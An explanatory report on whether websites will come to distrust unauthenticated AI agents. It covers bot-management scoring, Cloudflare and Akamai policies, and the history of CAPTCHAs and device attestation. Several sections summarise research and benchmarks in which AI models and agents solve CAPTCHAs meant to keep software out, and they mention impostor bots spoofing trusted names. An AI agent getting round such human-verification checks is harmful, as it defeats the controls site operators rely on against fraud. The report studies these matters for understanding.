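# Will the internet come to distrust unauthenticated AI agents, and who is excluded if it does?

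## What does it mean for an agent to be authenticated, and why do sites care?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to carry out tasks on websites for a person or an organisation. It can read pages, compare prices, fill in forms and pay. Agents for ordinary consumers spread quickly in the autumn of 2026. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on September 8. Six weeks later, more than 10 million people there and in Canada had set it up, and about a quarter of them used it on any given day, according to *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026).

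Authentication means proving an identity in a way that the other party can check. People do this when they sign in to an account, but most agents don't. An unauthenticated agent gives a site no verifiable proof of who runs it or whom it serves. Arkose Labs, which sells tools for controlling bots and agents, studied traffic on banking, gaming, technology and travel sites from July to September 2026. It found no verified identity in 97.7% of the agent sessions it judged legitimate (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). Authentication covers several kinds of proof, and whether shops, banks and railways keep admitting unauthenticated agents depends partly on which kind they want.

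### The parties to a ticket purchase

Suppose Maria tells an agent to buy her a train ticket for Friday morning, for no more than 60 euros. Maria is the user, the person on whose behalf the agent acts. The operator is whoever runs the agent and is responsible for its traffic, such as Meta for Muse or OpenAI for ChatGPT Agent. If Maria instead builds an agent on her own computer with an open-weight AI model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), she is also the operator.

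The railway's ticket shop is the site. It often sits behind a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare or Akamai whose servers stand between visitors and many sites. These companies also sell bot management, which means scoring, challenging, admitting or blocking automated traffic, so their software may turn the agent's request away before it reaches the railway's own machines. When the agent pays, a payment network such as Visa or Mastercard carries the charge between the railway's bank and Maria's, and its rules help settle who bears the loss if she later denies having bought the ticket.

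Asking whether Maria's agent is authenticated means asking who runs it, whom it serves, and what it may do. The railway wants to know who runs the agent so that it can contact or block them if the agent misbehaves. It wants to know whom the agent serves because Maria, a passenger for ten years, is a different customer from a reseller buying up the cheap fares. Maria decides what the agent may do, which in this case is to buy one ticket, on Friday, for 60 euros. When a user gives an agent limited authority in a form that others can check, this is called delegation.

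Answering one of these questions leaves the others open. Web Bot Auth, a draft internet standard, lets a site check an agent's signed requests against a key the operator publishes. If Maria's agent uses it, the railway knows which company runs the agent. But a thief with Maria's card number could have sent the same agent on the same errand, and the signature would be just as valid. Srinivasan (2026), in *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement*, distinguishes the identity of a provider from the authorisation of a particular user, and treats them as jobs for different protocols. If the agent instead works inside Maria's own browser, where she has already signed in, the railway knows the account but not that software is doing the clicking, whose software it is, or whether Maria agreed to a first-class seat at 140 euros.

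### What the railway can observe

When an ordinary visitor arrives, the railway has four pieces of information to judge it by. The first is a network address, which shows where the request entered the internet. A person at home usually connects through a household connection, while software on rented machines connects from a data centre, whose address shows little about who sent the software. PPC Land, reporting on a traffic analysis by the data-collection firm Decodo, points out that the address of a request from Ashburn or Frankfurt shows the country of the data centre, not the nationality of whoever initiated the request.

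Sites also receive the browser's description of itself, a line of text called the User-Agent header, but nothing verifies it. Any program can claim to be Chrome, as Srinivasan notes. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) reports Cloudflare data from June 2026 in which 78.6% of bot traffic and 68.3% of human traffic was labeled as Chrome. Muse also appears on networks as a Chrome browser, according to Arkose. Impostors also use the names of reputable bots. DataDome (2026), which sells bot protection, found that the most impersonated name on its network in early 2026 was Meta-ExternalAgent, one of Meta's crawlers, followed by ChatGPT-User.

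Cookies and logins are better evidence. A cookie is a small file that a site leaves in a browser to recognise it next time, and a login ties the visit to an account with a history. Galilee, Papper and Galloni observe in *Building an open Agentic Internet* that many sites already know the person behind a request from sign-ins and past purchases. But cookies and logins identify the customer, not the agent.

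How much of this an agent carries depends on where it runs. A hosted agent runs on its operator's servers, so the railway sees a data-centre address shared with thousands of strangers, and none of Maria's cookies unless she has signed in through the agent before. This can make an honest agent look suspicious. A local agent runs on Maria's own device, often in her own browser, and uses her address, cookies and open session, so it can be hard to tell apart from her.

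Both designs are in wide use, and the mix of agents changes quickly. HUMAN Security, which sells bot and fraud defences, counts the agents that reach its customers each month. In its *State of Agentic Traffic* (2026) for August, two products that run on the user's device, Perplexity's Comet browser and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, made up almost 63% of agent traffic. ChatGPT Agent, which runs on OpenAI's servers, made up about 20%. Rijo reports that by October Comet had fallen to 3.6% and Muse had 59%. If a railway had written a rule in the summer that covered only the agents it knew, the rule would have missed most of its agent traffic by autumn.

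Agents also differ from crawlers, which collect pages in bulk for a search index or for training AI models, not on behalf of a particular person. HUMAN Security's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026) divides AI-driven traffic into training crawlers, scrapers that fetch fresh facts such as prices for AI products, and agents that navigate pages, complete forms and carry out transactions. In December 2025 their shares were 74%, 24% and 1.7%. Fetchers such as ChatGPT-User, which opens a page because someone has just asked ChatGPT a question, are a borderline case because they serve a particular person, as agents do, but only read pages.

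Site owners have long used a file called robots.txt to state which crawlers may fetch which pages. Compliance is voluntary, so the file cannot stop a crawler that ignores it.

### How much traffic comes from agents

Estimates of the automated share of traffic range from about a third to well over half, mainly because they count different things. Cloudflare classed 39.3% of all requests on its network in October 2026 as automated, according to Elbeyoglu (2026), in *AI Bot Traffic by Country*. For web pages alone, excluding the images, scripts and data they load, Cloudflare's figure in August was about 60%, as reported in DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか*. A person's browser requests dozens of these additional files with every page, while a crawler often requests only the page, so bots account for a larger share of page requests than of all requests. Thales, a French technology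 group, put the automated share of 2025 traffic at 53%, according to Help Net Security's *Bad bots make up 40% of internet traffic*. Thales measures only the traffic it defends, and bots concentrate where there is something to attack. No company observes the whole web, as the PitchBook analyst Rudy Yang told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*.

Agents are a tiny share of web traffic. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors over 30 days ending in late November. Bots made up 44% of them and agents 0.2%, or about one in 300 visitors excluding bots. The sample comes from a few dozen customers of a two-month-old detection service, most of whom presumably signed up because they had a bot problem. Still, Packer sells agent detection and would gain from a larger number, which makes the small one easier to believe.

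Packer also checked the 0.2% figure against a Microsoft Clarity study that found 5.2 million agent sessions across 230,511 web projects. That is about 23 sessions per project, or less than one a day. Most guesses about those sites' total traffic would put the agent share even lower than 0.2%. The real share may be somewhat higher, since detection tends to miss agents that behave like people.

| Measured by | What it counted | Result | Commercial interest |
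|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, via Elbeyoglu | All requests on its network, October 2026 | 39.3% automated | Sells bot management and tools for agents |
| Cloudflare, via DeveloperZine | Requests for web pages only, August 2026 | About 60% automated | As above |
| Thales, via Help Net Security | Traffic it defends, 2025 | 53% automated | Sells bot protection |
| Packer | 9.8 million visitors with script-running browsers, November 2026 | 44% bots, 0.2% agents | Sells bot and agent detection |
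| HUMAN Security | AI-driven traffic only, December 2025 | 1.7% agents | Sells bot and fraud defences |

Agent traffic has grown very fast, but from almost nothing. On the sites HUMAN protects, it was 2.6 times as large in October 2026 as in September, and roughly eight times as large as in August. Most of that growth came from the arrival of one product, Muse, and Packer is right to be wary of extrapolating from only a few months of data.

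Even if agents are only one visitor in 500, a railway has reason to care about them because they do more than read the timetable. In the Clarity study, a quarter of agent sessions reached a checkout and a fifth submitted a form. HUMAN's October figure of 1.9% at checkout is compatible with this because HUMAN counts requests and Clarity counts sessions, and an agent may open forty pages of fares before it pays once. Arkose found agents on logins, registrations or checkouts at 65.2% of its customers.

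Those are the pages where a wrong guess does harm either way, by turning away a customer or letting in a fraudster. Galilee and colleagues, who work at Cloudflare, argue that an agent has a paying human behind it, so blocking the agent means blocking a customer. Cloudflare has a commercial interest in this view because it has tools to sell to sites that share it, but Arkose's data lend the argument some support. Arkose judged 77.4% of agent sessions legitimate, against 7.9% of sessions from known bots. However, it also identified 70.5% of registration sessions as attempts to open fake accounts, so a site that admits all automated traffic to its sign-up page risks letting in fake accounts.

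Behaviour is a poor way to tell benign agents from malicious ones. An agent that moves quickly through product pages and pays may be somebody's shopping assistant or a fraud operation, and HUMAN Security found the rates of benign and malicious automation within half a percentage point of each other. In Arkose's data, 96.8% of sessions by Instinct, a startup's agent, looked medium or high risk because of the techniques it used, but Arkose linked none of them to an attack. The best reason for a site to want proof of identity is that it would otherwise have to infer an agent's purpose from its behaviour.

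The railway earns money from each ticket it sells, whether a person or an agent buys it. But a newspaper funded by advertising earns nothing from a visitor that never looks at the ads, so it may want to keep out even a fully authenticated agent.

### Five ways to treat an unauthenticated agent

Between welcome and refusal there are several intermediate positions, and a site can take different ones on different pages. An unauthenticated agent on Maria's errand may meet any of these:

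- The same treatment as a person. The agent gets the pages, prices and limits that any visitor gets.
- Extra checks. The agent can finish the errand, but only after a further step such as a puzzle, a new login or a code sent to Maria's phone.
- Lower limits. The agent can use the whole site, but more slowly or in smaller amounts: fewer searches a minute, or one ticket at a time.
- Some pages only. The agent can read timetables and fares but cannot sign in or pay, so Maria has to finish the purchase herself.
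- Refusal. The agent gets nothing.

The mildest treatment, letting the agent in, is still common, often by default. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of automated test visitor to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). Some of these sites may not have detected the bots rather than chosen to admit them, but the agent gets in either way. Other sites add extra checks. TechnologyChecker detected a bot-defence product on about 19% of the 29.9 million business domains it crawls, most often Google's reCAPTCHA, which tests whether a visitor is human.

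Sites can set lower request limits for bots and return the code "429 Too Many Requests" when a bot exceeds them. Elbeyoglu found that sites on Cloudflare's network returned this code to 2.8% of AI-bot requests in October 2026, up from 0.6% in February. Akamai also lets its customers slow or delay AI bots instead of denying them access. Sites can also restrict agents to certain pages. Cloudflare scheduled a default for newly joining sites, starting September 15, 2026, that blocks agents on pages that carry advertising.

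Sites are refusing more requests from AI agents and other AI bots. HUMAN Security recorded a blocking rate of 21.9% for agent traffic in August, the highest it had seen. In the Cloudflare data, sites answered 17.1% of all AI-bot requests in October with "403 Forbidden", up from 9.6% in July. Fetchers that open a page for a waiting user had the highest refusal rate, at 34.9%, while the rate for Google's search crawler was 3.7% (both of these rates leave out six countries with anomalous data). Some of the refused requests probably came from impostors using a fetcher's name. The genuine fetchers had identified themselves to the site, and at present a visitor that does so can be refused when one that looks like Chrome would have been let in.

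## Why did tests of being human stop working?

Before AI agents became common, a site that doubted a visitor usually asked for proof of being human, not proof of identity. The usual test was the CAPTCHA, short for Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes its premise as economic. The site sets a task that takes a person little effort but takes software a lot of resources, so anyone who wants to register accounts or scrape pages at machine speed has to spend those resources thousands of times. A CAPTCHA therefore works only while its task remains demanding for software, and one popular design after another has stopped meeting that condition.

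### From distorted words to risk scores

The first CAPTCHAs, from around 2000, showed a distorted word and asked the visitor to type it. This worked while software was bad at reading warped letters, but by 2014 automated tools could read them with over 99% accuracy, according to *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues, 2023).

reCAPTCHA, which appeared in 2007, kept the distorted words but used people's answers to help transcribe scanned text. Google later bought it, and in 2014 brought out a second version, reCAPTCHA v2, which came to rely on photographs. The visitor has to pick out every square that contains, say, a bus or a fire hydrant. Now the bet was that software couldn't recognise everyday objects. As Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026), in *Robot Visions*, recount, a team that included Sivakorn reached 70.8% accuracy on these challenges as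 early as 2016.

By then the photographs were only part of the test. reCAPTCHA v2 starts with a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot", and Google scores the visitor on their browser, cookies and browsing history. Visitors with a good score get through with one click, and the rest get the photographs. Version 3 has no visible test. It gives the site a score between 0.0 (very suspicious) and 1.0 (very likely human), and the site chooses the cutoff. This approach assumed that bots wouldn't have a believable browsing history. Some people don't have one either, so many sites fall back on the photographs when the score leaves them unsure.

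### People against software

Searles and colleagues paid 1,400 people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's piecework site, to solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of ten types, and compared their results with the best published figures for software. On distorted text, people took 9 to 15 seconds and got 50% to 84% right, while software took under a second and got 99.8% right. On hCaptcha, a rival to reCAPTCHA, people took 18 to 32 seconds and got 71% to 81% right, while software took 14.9 seconds and got 98% right. The results were closer on reCAPTCHA's photographs, where people took 15 to 26 seconds and got 81% right, while software took 17.5 seconds and got 85% right.

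The comparison is a little unfair to people. The software figures come from earlier papers, which presumably reported their best attacks. For distorted text, human "accuracy" is how often people who saw the same word typed the same answer, and a difference in capital letters counted as disagreement. Ignoring capitals raises the range to 73% to 93%, which is still below the software's.

Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, trained an image-recognition model on about 14,000 labelled pictures to solve the photograph challenges. They ran it on Google's demonstration page, 50 to 100 times in most experiments. The final version passed every time, while earlier programs had passed 68% to 71% of the time. Its first guess was right 82.4% of the time, but reCAPTCHA gave it more challenges when it made mistakes, so it could still pass.

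A person also took the test under the same conditions. The person needed an average of 3.5 challenges to pass and the software needed 2.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.11). Only one person was tested, and failing to find a difference doesn't prove that there is none. But a useful test of being human should have shown a large difference in the person's favour.

I think the study's result on browsing history matters more for what came later.

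The same software faced an average of 8.4 challenges in a browser with no history or cookies, and 2.7 in a browser with a real person's history and cookies. It was equally good at recognising images in both, but Google trusted the second browser more. In practice, reCAPTCHA had become a way for Google to vouch for visitors it already knew, with a picture test for everyone else.

### How agents do on current tests

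Plesner and colleagues built their software for this one purpose. General-purpose agents did worse at first. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 20 types of interactive puzzle, and the best agent solved 40%, against 93.3% for people. Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs* tested three commercial models from 2025 on reCAPTCHA v2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56% and GPT-5 28%. GPT-5 often deliberated for so long that the challenge expired. Roundtable sells another way of proving that a visitor is human, so it had no reason to make CAPTCHAs look strong.

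The 2026 results are higher. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 90%. *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) made new puzzles of the 20 types in Open CaptchaWorld. Three commercial models solved 49% to 69% of them, and people solved 94.1%. Training on such puzzles raised a small open-weight model's score from 11.4% to 71.7%. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used free models on an ordinary laptop to pass 92.6% of 500 reCAPTCHA sessions on live sites.

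Some evidence suggests that these tests can still work. When Song and colleagues also checked whether the clicks and drags leading to an answer looked plausible, the best average score fell to 45%, and Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 23.8% on the same puzzle types. The researchers wrote those checks themselves, so the results may not apply to commercial services. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026), citing an Anthropic security document, reports that one of the company's models failed a CAPTCHA in September 2026. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) quotes an account of the model going over the same few shapes, looking for the odd one out, until time ran out. That is a single transcript, but it is consistent with the uneven benchmark scores.

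A test that agents pass 60% or 70% of the time is worse for honest users than for fraudsters. Someone who tries to open a thousand fake accounts and fails 300 times still has 700 accounts. Maria is buying one ticket, and if her agent fails the railway's test, she has to step in herself or go without.

### The price of a solved test

Long before AI models could solve CAPTCHAs, anyone could pay people to solve them. Searles and colleagues describe "CAPTCHA farms", sweatshop-like businesses that pay workers to do it all day. Motoyama and colleagues studied this market in 2010 and found retail prices as low as a dollar per thousand solutions.

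At that price, the test adds a tenth of a cent to the cost of a fake account. This may stop someone posting spam comments that earn less than that each, but it won't stop a reseller who expects to make 20 euros on a cheap train fare. hCaptcha (2026) argues that its tests still raise attackers' costs and slow them down. This is probably true, but how much it helps depends on what the attacker stands to gain.

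AI was at first more expensive than paying people to pass the tests. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a 2025 system that cost $0.024 per challenge and succeeded 60.7% of the time, or about four cents per success, some forty times the old price of human labour. Their own models have no per-attempt charge. Passing was already cheap when people did the work, and AI is now removing most of the remaining cost.

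### Who could not get through

The tests became cheaper for attackers to pass but remained a burden on legitimate visitors, and a much heavier one for some than for others. A blind person can't pick out buses in photos, so reCAPTCHA offers an audio version. Audio tests take longer. An earlier study cited by Searles and colleagues found that they took an average of 28.4 seconds, against 9.8 for distorted text. Software learned to solve audio tests too, and Plesner and colleagues note that reCAPTCHA limits how many of them a visitor may solve. This measure against bots also restricts the only version that some blind people can use.

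Solving time also rose with age, by about 0.09 seconds per year in Searles and colleagues' study, so a 75-year-old would take about four and a half seconds longer than a 25-year-old. They also cite anecdotal reports that users of Tor, a network that hides where a visitor connects from, get more tests and harder ones. Similarly, Plesner and colleagues' software faced a median of 13 challenges through a virtual private network, whose connection many customers share, and 9 without one, though the number of runs was small. People who clear their cookies to protect their privacy lose the history that would have let them skip the photograph tests.

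Many people give up on CAPTCHAs. Of 574 people who started a follow-up study by Searles and colleagues, 30% dropped out, although they were being paid. Those who thought they were testing account sign-up forms were more than twice as likely to leave as those who knew the task was to solve CAPTCHAs. Customers may be more patient than crowd workers earning about a dollar, but a shop has reason to worry about losing even a small share of them.

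### Vouching for the device

Apple gave similar reasons in 2022 for its alternative, Private Access Tokens. According to Thurrott's *Apple Offers Alternative to CAPTCHAS in iOS 16 and macOS Ventura*, the company argued that CAPTCHAs drive away customers, are hard for people with disabilities and can help track visitors. With the tokens, Apple vouches for the visitor's device, so the site doesn't need to test the visitor's abilities.

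When a site asks for a token, the visitor's iPhone or Mac contacts Apple. Apple checks the iCloud account on the device and uses certificates stored in the device's security chip to check the device itself, as Changelog's *How Apple could kill CAPTCHAs* explains. If the checks succeed, the device gets a signed token to pass to the site. The site can verify the signature but doesn't learn who the visitor is. The token is therefore a simple anonymous credential, which proves cryptographically that its holder belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is.

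Cloudflare built the tokens into its own visitor checks and promoted them as a cure for CAPTCHAs that waste 500 years of human time a day. It also told readers that the tokens would validate them as real humans. That goes too far, because a token is evidence of a genuine device with an account in good standing and can't show whether Maria or a local agent on her laptop is choosing the seat. At launch, people with Android phones, Windows computers or Apple devices too old for the new software still had to solve CAPTCHAs.

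In 2023 Google engineers proposed a related system for Chrome, called Web Environment Integrity. A site could request a token certifying facts about a visitor's software and device, such as that the browser was running on a secure Android phone. According to 9to5Google, the intended uses included detecting bulk account creation, fake engagement on social media and automated visits to advertisements.

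The proposal met fierce opposition. In *Intent to Prototype* (2023), the public thread where the engineers announced it, one participant with a rooted phone (one whose owner has taken full control of its software) objected that the system could lock them out of parts of the web even though they were a legitimate user. The objection is strong because a device check can show that someone has modified the phone but not why. Another complaint was that site owners would gain power over what software their visitors run. Critics also compared the proposal to digital rights management, which restricts what people can do with films and music they have bought.

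In November Google (2023) announced that the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal. Google kept a narrower version for web content embedded in Android apps.

Apple's and Google's systems both relied on a manufacturer or software company to vouch for the visitor's equipment, but only Google's caused an uproar. One likely reason is that Apple presented its tokens as a way to skip a CAPTCHA, so people without a token were no worse off than before. Another is that so many people use Chrome that a site could have required Google's token and still kept most of its customers, whereas it would have lost most of them by refusing everyone without an Apple device.

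In 2026, Google expanded reCAPTCHA into a service called Cloud Fraud Defense, which can ask a visitor to scan a QR code with a phone. Google Cloud says the aim is to make automated fraud "economically unviable", which is the original premise of the CAPTCHA. On Android the check requires a recent version of Google Play Services, so phones without Google's software fail it by default, as Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) points out. However, Google labels the check experimental and still offers picture and audio tests to people who can't complete it.

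### When sites don't ask for a voucher

This history suggests that when a test of being human fails, sites look for a third party to vouch for the visitor but rarely remove the old test. Google's browsing-history scores, Apple's tokens and the QR code all left the CAPTCHA in place for people with no one to vouch for them, even though bots have already learned to pass it.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere, because many sites never tested their visitors. Searles and colleagues cite a survey that found CAPTCHAs on 15.2 million of 673 million websites, or about 2%. Many of the others are probably small or abandoned sites with little to protect. Among the million most popular sites, Sivakorn and Gottlieb put the share at just over a quarter. DataDome's test bots got into popular sites easily, which also suggests that tolerating bots is common. For a site that only publishes pages, letting in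 an extra bot may do less harm than annoying a reader. The case for a voucher is stronger at sign-ups, logins and checkouts.

Some companies now go further and encourage agents to use their services. Fortune (2026) reports that Visa, Stripe, DoorDash and others have launched command-line tools that let agents send requests without clicking through web pages. About a quarter of developers now design their programming interfaces mainly for agents, and over half cite unauthorised agent access as a security concern. These interfaces usually require an account and a secret key, so the company normally knows which customer each agent belongs to.

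## How do sites sort automated visitors today?

Most agents visit ordinary web pages rather than interfaces that require a secret key. To handle them, sites depend on bot management software, which estimates whether a visitor is a person or a program and then applies a rule for how to treat it. The software's vendor supplies the estimate and, in many cases, also wrote the rule, which the site owner is supposed to set.

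### One request, from arrival to verdict

Maria's agent asks the railway's ticket shop for Friday's fares. The request first reaches the content delivery network, where bot-management software checks the name the visitor gives. A name alone doesn't prove who the visitor is, so Akamai recommends checking at least two facts. Well-known bots mostly come from predictable network addresses, so if a request labelled ChatGPT-User comes from one of OpenAI's usual addresses, the software can match it to a list of known bots. If Maria's agent gives no name, or calls itself Chrome, the software needs indirect evidence.

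Some of that evidence is the reputation of the visitor's address. If an address sent thousands of password guesses yesterday, that counts against whoever uses it today, even if it is someone else. The software also examines how the visitor's program opens an encrypted connection, since programs do this differently, and a script on the page can check whether the browser behaves like the one it identifies itself as. A mismatch is suspicious but proves little, because unusual browsers and strict privacy settings can also cause one.

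Sites also judge visitors by their behaviour, such as how fast they move and in what order they open pages. Cloudflare's *Changelog* describes a tool called Precursor that follows a visitor through a whole session and revises its assessment along the way.

A machine-learning model combines all this into a score. On a scale from 1 (surely a bot) to 99 (surely a person), the railway might challenge any visitor scoring below 30. Suppose two agents are on the same errand for Maria, and neither has proved who it is or whom it acts for. A hosted agent with a data-centre address and an unfamiliar browser, which opened forty fare pages in two minutes, might score 12. A local agent on her laptop, with her household address and a cookie from her last trip, might score 55.

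The railway's rules then use the score to determine whether to admit, challenge, slow or block the visitor. With Precursor, for example, an owner can leave most of a site open and require a challenge only before checkout. Some site owners ask for payment instead. Cloudflare sends AI crawlers more than a billion "402 Payment Required" responses a day, according to webhosting.today's *Cloudflare built a tool that scores sites on AI readiness* (2026).

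Not every site owner can set rules this precise. Cloudflare provides scores for individual requests only to its Enterprise customers, and recommends that version for shops and banks. Its simpler products don't let an owner write rules based on the score or single out particular pages.

The scoring also changes over time. Cloudflare used to release its model in numbered versions but now retrains it more often, testing each update on live traffic before it affects anyone. More frequent retraining should catch new attack tools sooner, but it also means Maria's agent could pass on Monday and fail on Thursday even if neither she nor the railway had changed anything.

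### What a small error rate costs

Suppose the railway has a million visitors a day, in the proportions that Packer measured: 440,000 bots, 2,000 agents and 558,000 people. If its software catches 95% of the bots and wrongly stops 1% of the people, it stops 418,000 bots and 5,580 people a day. Although 98.7% of the bots and people it stops are bots, it still wrongly stops customers about two million times a year.

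The same error rates give very different results on pages with a different mix of visitors:

| Page | Visitors | Bots stopped | People stopped | Share of those stopped who were people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site, 44% bots | 1,000,000 | 418,000 | 5,580 | 1.3% |
| Checkout, 1% bots | 10,000 | 95 | 99 | 51% |
| Sign-up, 70.5% bots | 10,000 | 6,698 | 30 | 0.4% |

The bot share at checkout is invented, and the sign-up share is Arkose's figure for attempts to open fake accounts. With these shares, a strict rule at sign-up turns away few honest customers, while at a checkout with few bots, most of the visitors it stops may be people trying to pay.

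Honest agents fare worse than people because the software looks for automation. HUMAN Security's blocking rate for agent traffic was 21.9% in August. At that rate, the railway would turn away about 440 of its 2,000 agents each day. This estimate is rough because HUMAN counts requests rather than visitors, and some of the sites intended to block agents.

An agent that has to visit more pages is more likely to be wrongly stopped. If each page carried an independent 1% chance of a wrongful stop, an agent would get through forty pages only 67% of the time (0.99 to the power of 40). In practice the chances aren't independent, because the software checks much the same evidence on every page, so some agents will pass every time while others keep failing.

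Some wrongful refusals are unrelated to the visitor. Cloudflare's changelog records a fault that affected certain requests from programs on its own platform to customers' sites. The bot-management software could evaluate an internal Cloudflare connection instead of the original visitor, and some requests wrongly received a "403 Forbidden" error. Cloudflare has fixed the fault, but neither a user nor an operator could have diagnosed it from outside.

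### Lists of known bots

An operator can avoid some of this guesswork by getting its software onto a vendor's list of verified bots. Until July 2026, Cloudflare's standard tools admitted every bot on its list by default. *Your site, your rules*, by Lee and Becker, explains that a verified bot now gets in only if the site admits its category, so a site that refuses training crawlers also refuses the verified ones.

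To get on the list, an operator has to show that its bot represents itself honestly and doesn't abuse the access it gets. Cloudflare also withholds verified status from bots that reproduce a site's content in full. Losing the status would hurt an operator, since more than 20% of web domains use Cloudflare. The same programme has a separate class for signed agents. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* introduces this class as a way for sites to let particular agents in while still blocking bad actors.

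Lee and Becker write that non-verified bots are "still default blocked". They are describing the baseline in Cloudflare's Bot Fight Mode (the basic offering) and in the rule templates for Enterprise customers, not a rule for every site behind Cloudflare. The block also applies only to visitors that the software has identified as bots, which wouldn't include Maria's local agent, with its score of 55.

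Lists work less well when one company's platform runs software for thousands of others. A shop may trust the platform without trusting every hobbyist who uses it. Lee and Becker propose that the platform pass along the name of the operator behind each request, so that a site's rule for that operator still applies when the request comes through intermediaries. A small developer would then need sites to trust them as well as their host.

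Akamai divides bots into "good" or "verified" and "bad" or "unverified". These labels equate being unverified with being bad, but a bot that nobody has vetted may be good. Akamai acknowledges that some good agents may end up in the bad group if they can't authenticate themselves. It argues that sites should judge a bot's intent as well as its identity, and that refusing all AI bots won't be sustainable. It also offers an alternative to refusal, through partners that charge bots for access.

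Akamai has evidence that blocking only declared bots misses most scraping. At a group of publishers, its detection tools found eight times as much traffic from scraping platforms as from declared AI bots. Akamai notes that part of the gap exists because the declared bots had obeyed the publishers' robots.txt files and stayed away. Akamai sells the detection tools, so the exact multiple deserves some caution.

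DataDome also wants sites to classify visitors by intent and has little faith in fixed blocklists. According to digit.fyi, only 2.8% of the websites DataDome tested in 2025 had full protection against bots, down from 8.4% a year earlier. All three vendors now advise against treating every AI visitor alike, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because they all sell tools for telling visitors apart.

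### What happened to Cloudflare's defaults

Default settings matter because many owners never change them, and Cloudflare's defaults apply to more sites than most. Cloudflare has let customers block AI crawlers with one click since July 2024, according to The Decoder's *Cloudflare replaces its blanket AI bot block with granular controls*. Lee and Becker link the option to a campaign in July 2025, when Cloudflare also launched a marketplace where sites could charge crawlers. In both years the main complaint was that AI companies took text to train their models and gave nothing back, and there was little discussion of agents that shop for people.

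In July 2026 Cloudflare replaced the single switch with three, which customers on free plans can also use. The Search switch covers crawlers that collect pages for search, and the Training switch covers those that collect pages for training. The Agent switch covers both fetchers such as ChatGPT-User and agents that operate a browser. A site owner can allow each kind of visitor, block it everywhere, or block it only on pages with ads.

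Cloudflare scheduled a default for September 15 that would block both agents and Training traffic on new domains' pages with ads. It reasoned that an ad shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. Existing free customers who hadn't changed their settings by that date would also have moved to the new defaults, Search Engine Journal reported.

By November the default for agents was different. Digital Matters' *Cloudflare Agent Controls* (2026), which describes Cloudflare's documentation as of November 8, gives these settings for new domains:

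| Kind of traffic | Default announced in July | Default in November |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Allow | Allow |
| Agent | Block on pages with ads | Allow |
| Training | Block on pages with ads | Allow |

Cloudflare either dropped the block before September 15 or reversed it within eight weeks. It now recommends in its documentation that site owners allow personal agents.

Cloudflare also dropped the part of its July plan that would have blocked Googlebot on sites that refuse AI training (Rijo, 2026, *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*). The block would have applied because Googlebot collects pages for both training and search, and those sites would have risked disappearing from Google's results. Few customers would have welcomed that, since about 17% of Cloudflare's sites block training but fewer than 1% block search. A site's refusal of training now becomes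 a rule in robots.txt, which Microsoft's Bing plans to honour from early 2027.

Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) presents the new arrangement, along with an "Accountable" label for such crawlers, as a model the company shares with Apple, Google and Microsoft. Those three, among the largest operators on the web, got terms that rely partly on their promises, while an unknown developer's bot is given a score.

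On November 4, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced more control over personal agents. A site owner can now see which recognised agents visit, which pages they request and how the site responds, and can set a separate rule for each of the most common agents. The railway could therefore admit Muse if it trusts it, and block another popular agent that it doesn't trust. However, Digital Matters points out that changing the general policy for agents later also updates the rules for individual agents, so an owner who sets the general policy to "block" may undo an exception made for Muse.

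Some customers can also act on one account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent. If a reseller is using Muse to buy up cheap fares, the railway can stop that account and leave Maria's alone. The feature is in early access and, for now, identifies agents only at login and sign-up. Akamai wants the same kind of selective response, because otherwise one dishonest user can get an agent blocked for honest users too.

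Cloudflare steers sites away from blanket blocking because it "stops working when the majority of traffic is agentic", according to a position paper quoted in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026). The position paper gives no date for that majority. Agents were about one visitor in 500 in Packer's sample, so most sites could still block them all and lose few sales, which makes the argument better as a forecast than as advice for this year.

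All these controls cover only agents that Cloudflare recognises. Others "appear as ordinary traffic", according to its changelog. Allowing agents doesn't exempt them from scoring, since Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* defines that setting only as adding no block of its own. A site whose owner allows agents can therefore still challenge or refuse an unknown agent that looks automated.

### How many sites have a policy for agents?

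Most sites publish a robots.txt file. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) found one on 94% of 12 million sites, and Cloudflare found one on 78% of the 200,000 most visited domains in April 2026. But a file that keeps search crawlers out of a few folders doesn't determine whether an agent may buy a ticket.

Maango, whose founder builds infrastructure for agents, ran the largest survey of rules aimed at AI. It crawled 999,316 of the million most popular domains in February 2026 and found that 90% had no machine-readable policy for AI agents (*Study of 1M Domains Finds 90% Have Zero AI Agent Permissions Policy*). The survey's author, who posts on Hacker News as mehula, counts eight competing standards for stating such a policy and says most agents check none of them.

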